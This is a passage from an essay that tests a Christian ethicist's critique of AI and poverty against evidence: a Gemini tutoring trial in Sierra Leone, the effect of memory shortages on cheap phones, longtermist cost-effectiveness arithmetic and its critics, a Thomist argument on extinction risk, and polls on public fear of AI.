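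Checketts still relies on "responsible action from those working in financial and civic sectors", and he does not mention unions, although his interest in poverty began partly with Catholics who supported them. He concludes that these are moral problems that technical fixes will not solve. Lushombo (2026), speaking at the Vatican press conference on the encyclical, similarly wanted education to help people question "the unchecked power of technocracy".

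He is also more positive about AI in the article than he was in the lecture. In 2024 he said AI was generally not worth its cost, but in 2026 he called it an "incredibly powerful tool" for strengthening national economies and said it had been very helpful in science and maths education. Some of the change may be because he was writing for a Catholic newspaper about a pope's letter, but he had never rejected AI entirely. He had already praised AlphaFold and told AI and Faith that European Union projects to improve crop yields, factory safety and care for the elderly could be truly beneficial.

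### Who benefits?

Checketts proposes that Christians test such projects by asking who benefits. If nobody can say unequivocally that the poor do, Christians should pause. If others benefit at the expense of the poor, they should resist. If a project further disadvantages and harms the poor, they should "take drastic steps of change", though he does not specify the steps. The last two cases overlap, because a project that benefits others at the expense of the poor already harms the poor.

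A tutoring project in Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, is a good case on which to try the test. In *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026) studied 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. They randomly assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of pupils shared tablets or computers, and teachers planned the lessons and led the discussion. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same training.

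Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The researchers equate this with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

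Pupils who started out stronger gained more, with the benefit rising by about 0.20 for each standard deviation in their starting level. If it rises at the same rate across all levels, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained only 0.06. Teachers reported that some pupils struggled with reading and with using computers. The researchers say that new classroom technology often widens gaps in this way. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says Google wants tools that help most where the need is greatest.

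Applied strictly, Checketts's test would require a pause, because the weakest pupils may have gained almost nothing. But pausing would be a poor decision if it took a useful tutor away from other poor children. Continuing, with extra reading support for those who are behind, would make more sense. The test needs to account for projects that help some poor people more than others.

The trial counts against a flat claim that AI does not help the poor. It weakens his argument about profit less, because Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Local teachers shaped how the system was used, but poor people did not design it from the beginning. The trial compared the system with ordinary lessons, so it does not show whether a government could do more by spending the same money on teachers or books.

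Phones provide evidence on the other side. AI data centres and phones both need large quantities of memory chips. The market research firm IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and another 12.6 per cent in 2027. It expects a much steeper fall for phones under $200, from 533 million shipped in 2025 to 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

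That does not mean 353 million people will go without a phone, because some will pay $220 for one that used to cost $180, and others will keep an old one or buy second-hand. The forecasts have also changed quickly. Circuits Assembly's *Smartphone shipments to fall 13% in 2026 on memory shortage* reported an earlier IDC forecast of a modest recovery in 2027. But IDC was already warning then that phones under $100 might become permanently unprofitable to make, and that shipments to the Middle East and Africa would drop by a fifth.

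The 2025 figure is awkward for Checketts, because companies seeking profit made those half a billion cheap phones. The forecast is still among the best evidence for his view that spending on AI can take resources from the poor. Data-centre companies can pay more for memory, and the makers of the cheapest phones have the least room to raise prices without losing customers. This can happen even if nobody holds a narrow idea of intelligence or looks down on poor people. If the forecast is right, some of the families who could gain most from an AI tutor will find it harder to afford a device that runs one.

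## How well does the critique apply to longtermism and existential risk?

Longtermists argue in detail for spending money on disasters that may never happen, and their argument starts with mosquito nets, which Checketts accuses wealthy Westerners of neglecting. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now.

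### The argument in numbers

Distributing insecticide-treated nets saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill use this as a rough upper limit on the good that $100 can do in the near future. Their most cautious estimate of the number of people still to come is 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious machines. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion.

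Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. Multiplying that probability by the cautious figure for the lives at stake gives an expected value of a million lives saved. Saving that many with nets would cost $4 billion, so if the project costs less than that, it does more expected good than spending the same money on nets.

It is hard to know what such a reduction costs. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They also consider a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001 per cent and thinks $1 billion would prevent only 0.001 per cent of those catastrophes.

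| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 100 trillion people are still to come | Lives saved if a million trillion are |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 |
| AI safety, their estimate | 100 | 1 million |
| AI safety, sceptic's assumptions | 0.001 | 10 |

If 100 trillion people are still to come, bed nets are more cost-effective than asteroid detection or pandemic work. Only AI safety is more cost-effective than nets, by a factor of 4,000, but Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence about AI. They think the sceptic's combination of assumptions is unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious. So their argument depends on either a guess about AI or a much larger future population.

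### An objection from Checketts's premises

The following objection is a reconstruction, because Checketts does not develop it against longtermism himself.

The critique starts from Checketts's view that people without savings reasonably put this month's survival ahead of larger gains later. The longtermist calculation looks like a pure case of what he calls "ideal choice", in which someone with no rent due surveys every possible future and picks the option with the largest expected payoff. A mother in a malarial district can't change the result by explaining what a bed net would mean to her, because the calculation already counts her child's life in full, and the longtermist option still comes out 4,000 times better than the net.

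Greaves and MacAskill assume that a benefit does not matter less merely because it comes later, and they concede that even a modest discount for time would defeat their argument. One version of the objection, that only the rich can accept this assumption, fails. The household that took $200 now over $300 later was short of cash, which does not mean it believed that later people matter less. Many poor parents go without so that their children will do better.

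Giving extra weight to the poor doesn't reverse the result either. If each life saved by a net counted as 1,000 lives, the 0.025 in the table would become 25, still well below 100. To reverse it, the preferential option for the poor would have to work as a rule that urgent needs take priority over any such calculation. But that rule would also forbid research on a malaria vaccine whenever the money could buy nets today.

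The remaining objection is about who decides. The value of AI safety in the first column falls from 100 lives to 0.001 when two guesses change. The people making these guesses are mostly philosophers, AI researchers and donors, and those who would go without nets have no part in it. This is a good reason not to decide the matter on the guesses alone, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Three other lines of criticism

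Alice Crary blames longtermism's method in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that nobody can recognise an injustice by measuring welfare from a detached point of view, because its history and the institutions that sustain it make it unjust. In her view, longtermists therefore favour remedies that leave those institutions alone. She complains that Ord and MacAskill's proposals on climate change include clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements but no substantial social change.

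Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, goes further and calls longtermism the main ideological instrument of the companies building AGI. She had earlier described it as an outgrowth of effective altruism, but now says its ideas circulated in Silicon Valley first. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The institute is an awkward example, though, because in 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

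Crary rejects effective altruism as a whole, including its work on poverty, because she thinks it draws effort away from movements for social change. Checketts is less hostile to the original idea, since he complains partly that the movement strayed from Peter Singer's demand that the rich give to people in need. His premises also count against her view, because a transformed economy is a distant benefit too, and a family that needs a bed net this season can't wait for it.

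Checketts cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, who examine the origins of longtermism and related ideas. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they group transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under their acronym TESCREAL. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Torres also says that a second wave of eugenics turned from selective breeding to technologies such as genetic engineering and AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

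This history ties Checketts's general warning about eugenics to specific people and organisations. But overlapping membership does not show that a particular argument depends on eugenic beliefs, and Greaves and MacAskill count every life equally. In a more damaging example, Crary reports that one longtermist argued for saving lives in rich countries over lives in poor ones, on the grounds that people in rich countries are more innovative and productive and so matter more to humanity's future. Even a calculation that counts every life equally can produce that ranking if it includes what each person contributes to later generations. Longtermist reasoning then gives poor people's lives lower priority, which is what Checketts fears will follow from a narrow idea of intelligence.

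Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on where anyone's ideas came from, and that someone who fears extinction could accept. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that engineers cannot properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper is closer to longtermism than either of these. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that powerful AI carries long-term risks. They object to treating AGI as inevitable and to presenting experts' personal judgments as measured frequencies. They also think longtermists may overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against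 an existential threat.

Checketts starts from the experience of the poor, while Loi and colleagues start from basic rights, which cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Their approach lets a secular reader put urgent claims first without accepting Checketts's theology. They also propose that assessments of an AI system's effect on rights include input from diverse groups.

Loi and colleagues' charge of inevitability does not fit Greaves and MacAskill, who reason from a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their funding figures weaken Greaves and MacAskill's argument more. Greaves and MacAskill say that neglect of the problem is crucial to their argument, and reported in 2021 that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on it, spent under $30 million a year. By 2025, according to Loi and colleagues, Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research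 on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The first figure is annual and the second is a total, so they are not directly comparable, but an extra dollar probably achieves less now than it did in 2021.

### What longtermists can reply

Anyone who cares about people whom nobody hears, as Checketts does, has reason to care about future people, who have even less of a voice than the poor. A poor person can vote, protest or join a union, but someone born in 2300 can't influence decisions made now. This also creates a difficulty, because future people can never contradict those who claim to speak for them, as poor people can and do.

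Some readers will answer that a person who is never born loses nothing, so most of the lives in the table should not be counted. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that AI could also leave an enormous population living badly, for instance if an authoritarian government used superintelligence to make its rule permanent. This should especially trouble Checketts, because people with little power would lose any prospect of gaining more.

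Extinction would also kill the poor who are alive today. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes the point that nobody has to be a longtermist to worry about the largest AI risks. Suppose only the 8 billion people now living count. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Nets are about three times cheaper. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the cost falls to $250 and AI safety wins easily. (A catastrophe late in the century would come after many of these people had died, so the true costs would be somewhat higher.)

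MacAskill made a similar case in dollars at the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), starting from the US government's estimate that preventing one death is worth roughly $10 million. That method is less suitable for a dispute about poverty, because how much people will pay for safety depends on their wealth.

Effective altruists can add that they also pay for bed nets. This fully answers the critique for donors who buy them, but less fully for the movement's leaders. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, cites a 2018 survey in which those leaders rated work on the far future 33 times as effective as work on poverty. How much money should follow from such a rating is a separate question. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, hold that the standard arguments for longtermism establish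 only a minimal form of it and leave open whether a more expansive form is correct.

An idea can come from rich people and still be true. A landlord who warns of a gas leak may be worried about his building, but his tenants should still get out, and they may also want someone else to check the pipes.

### A Christian duty to prevent extinction

Not all Christian writers side with Checketts. The theologian Oliver Dürr takes up the criticism of TESCREAL in *Transhumanism*, but Stefan Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, draws on the theology of Thomas Aquinas to argue that reducing the risk of extinction is extremely important.

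Riedener focuses on cases where humanity destroys itself without leaving an intelligent successor. He gives three reasons why this would be a grave wrong. It would end humanity's pursuit of its natural purpose, which includes raising new generations. It would be an act of pride, because people would have overestimated their control of a technology and, in effect, made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. And it would destroy the most valuable part of creation.

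Riedener also considers whether Christians can leave the risk of extinction to God, and compares it with the risk of a road accident. A driver who trusts in providence still has to check the brakes, and good intentions don't excuse speeding through a crossing to reach a meeting on time. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is a "perfect" duty, which people can't discharge by doing good elsewhere. On his account it isn't charity, so Christians should not weigh it against helping the poor.

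Riedener then says that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reducing existential risks rather than to disaster relief. This step is doubtful. If the duty is not to cause extinction, it falls mainly on the companies building dangerous systems and the governments that permit them, just as a duty to drive carefully falls on drivers and does not oblige every pedestrian to pay for better brakes. These companies and governments could meet the duty by slowing down or paying for safety themselves, without taking anything from the poor. Riedener avoids the difficulty by treating humanity as a single agent, but Checketts would want to know which people are creating the risk.

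Riedener and Checketts are closer on pride, since Checketts's charge of idolatry also concerns people who put too much faith in what they have made. But they disagree about human value. Riedener follows Aquinas in grounding human dignity in the intellect, and Checketts thinks that link endangers the poor. Riedener also leaves open whether the universe might become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason replaced humanity, a possibility Checketts has good reason to reject.

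### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint assumes that fear of one danger crowds out concern about another, and researchers can test that assumption.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes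 were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they saw. There was a sign of distraction in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

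This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but Checketts's version is different. The immediate harms in the study came from AI, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, while he worries about neglect of hunger and homelessness. He is also concerned about where charitable money goes, and a donor who cares equally about two causes still can't give the same $100 to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

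### Who worries?

Fear of extinction from AI is widespread, not mainly an elite preoccupation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

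Americans' views of AI in general do differ by income. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked them whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives.

| Household income | More good | More harm |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 59% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 30% |

Only 5 per cent of all respondents thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Fox News found a similar pattern among voters. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54 per cent viewed AI favourably, compared with 43 per cent of voters overall. Neither question was about extinction, so these figures can't show whether poorer people fear it more, but they support Checketts's view that enthusiasm for AI comes disproportionately from the well-off.

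People can also tell a pollster they are concerned about an issue without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. This is roughly what Checketts's account of scarcity would predict, since people with bills to pay may put a distant danger second even when they believe in it. Testing this would require a breakdown by income, because better-off voters may rank AI just as low.

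Most Americans do not seem to think they must choose between the two kinds of concern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But even low-income Americans are rich compared with people who need mosquito nets. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes wealthy parties in the global North for putting existential risk above all other risks, and polls of Americans are not evidence against that criticism.

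### Between the two camps

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology itself. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow.

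The idea that institutions largely determine what AI does to people is a more secure starting point for Checketts's concerns than his own doubt that anyone will achieve AGI. If the idea is right, it matters a great deal who controls a benefits office or a hospital, however capable the software becomes.

Kapoor and his colleagues urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience need not favour the poor, since a government could protect its banks before its clinics. But some spending on resilience would help both the poor and future generations. In the first column of the table, $100 spent on health systems saves 0.02 future lives, slightly fewer than the lives the same money would save now if spent on nets. That figure excludes the patients clinics would treat in the meantime. If governments built clinics first in the places with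 the fewest doctors, Checketts and a longtermist could support the same budget.
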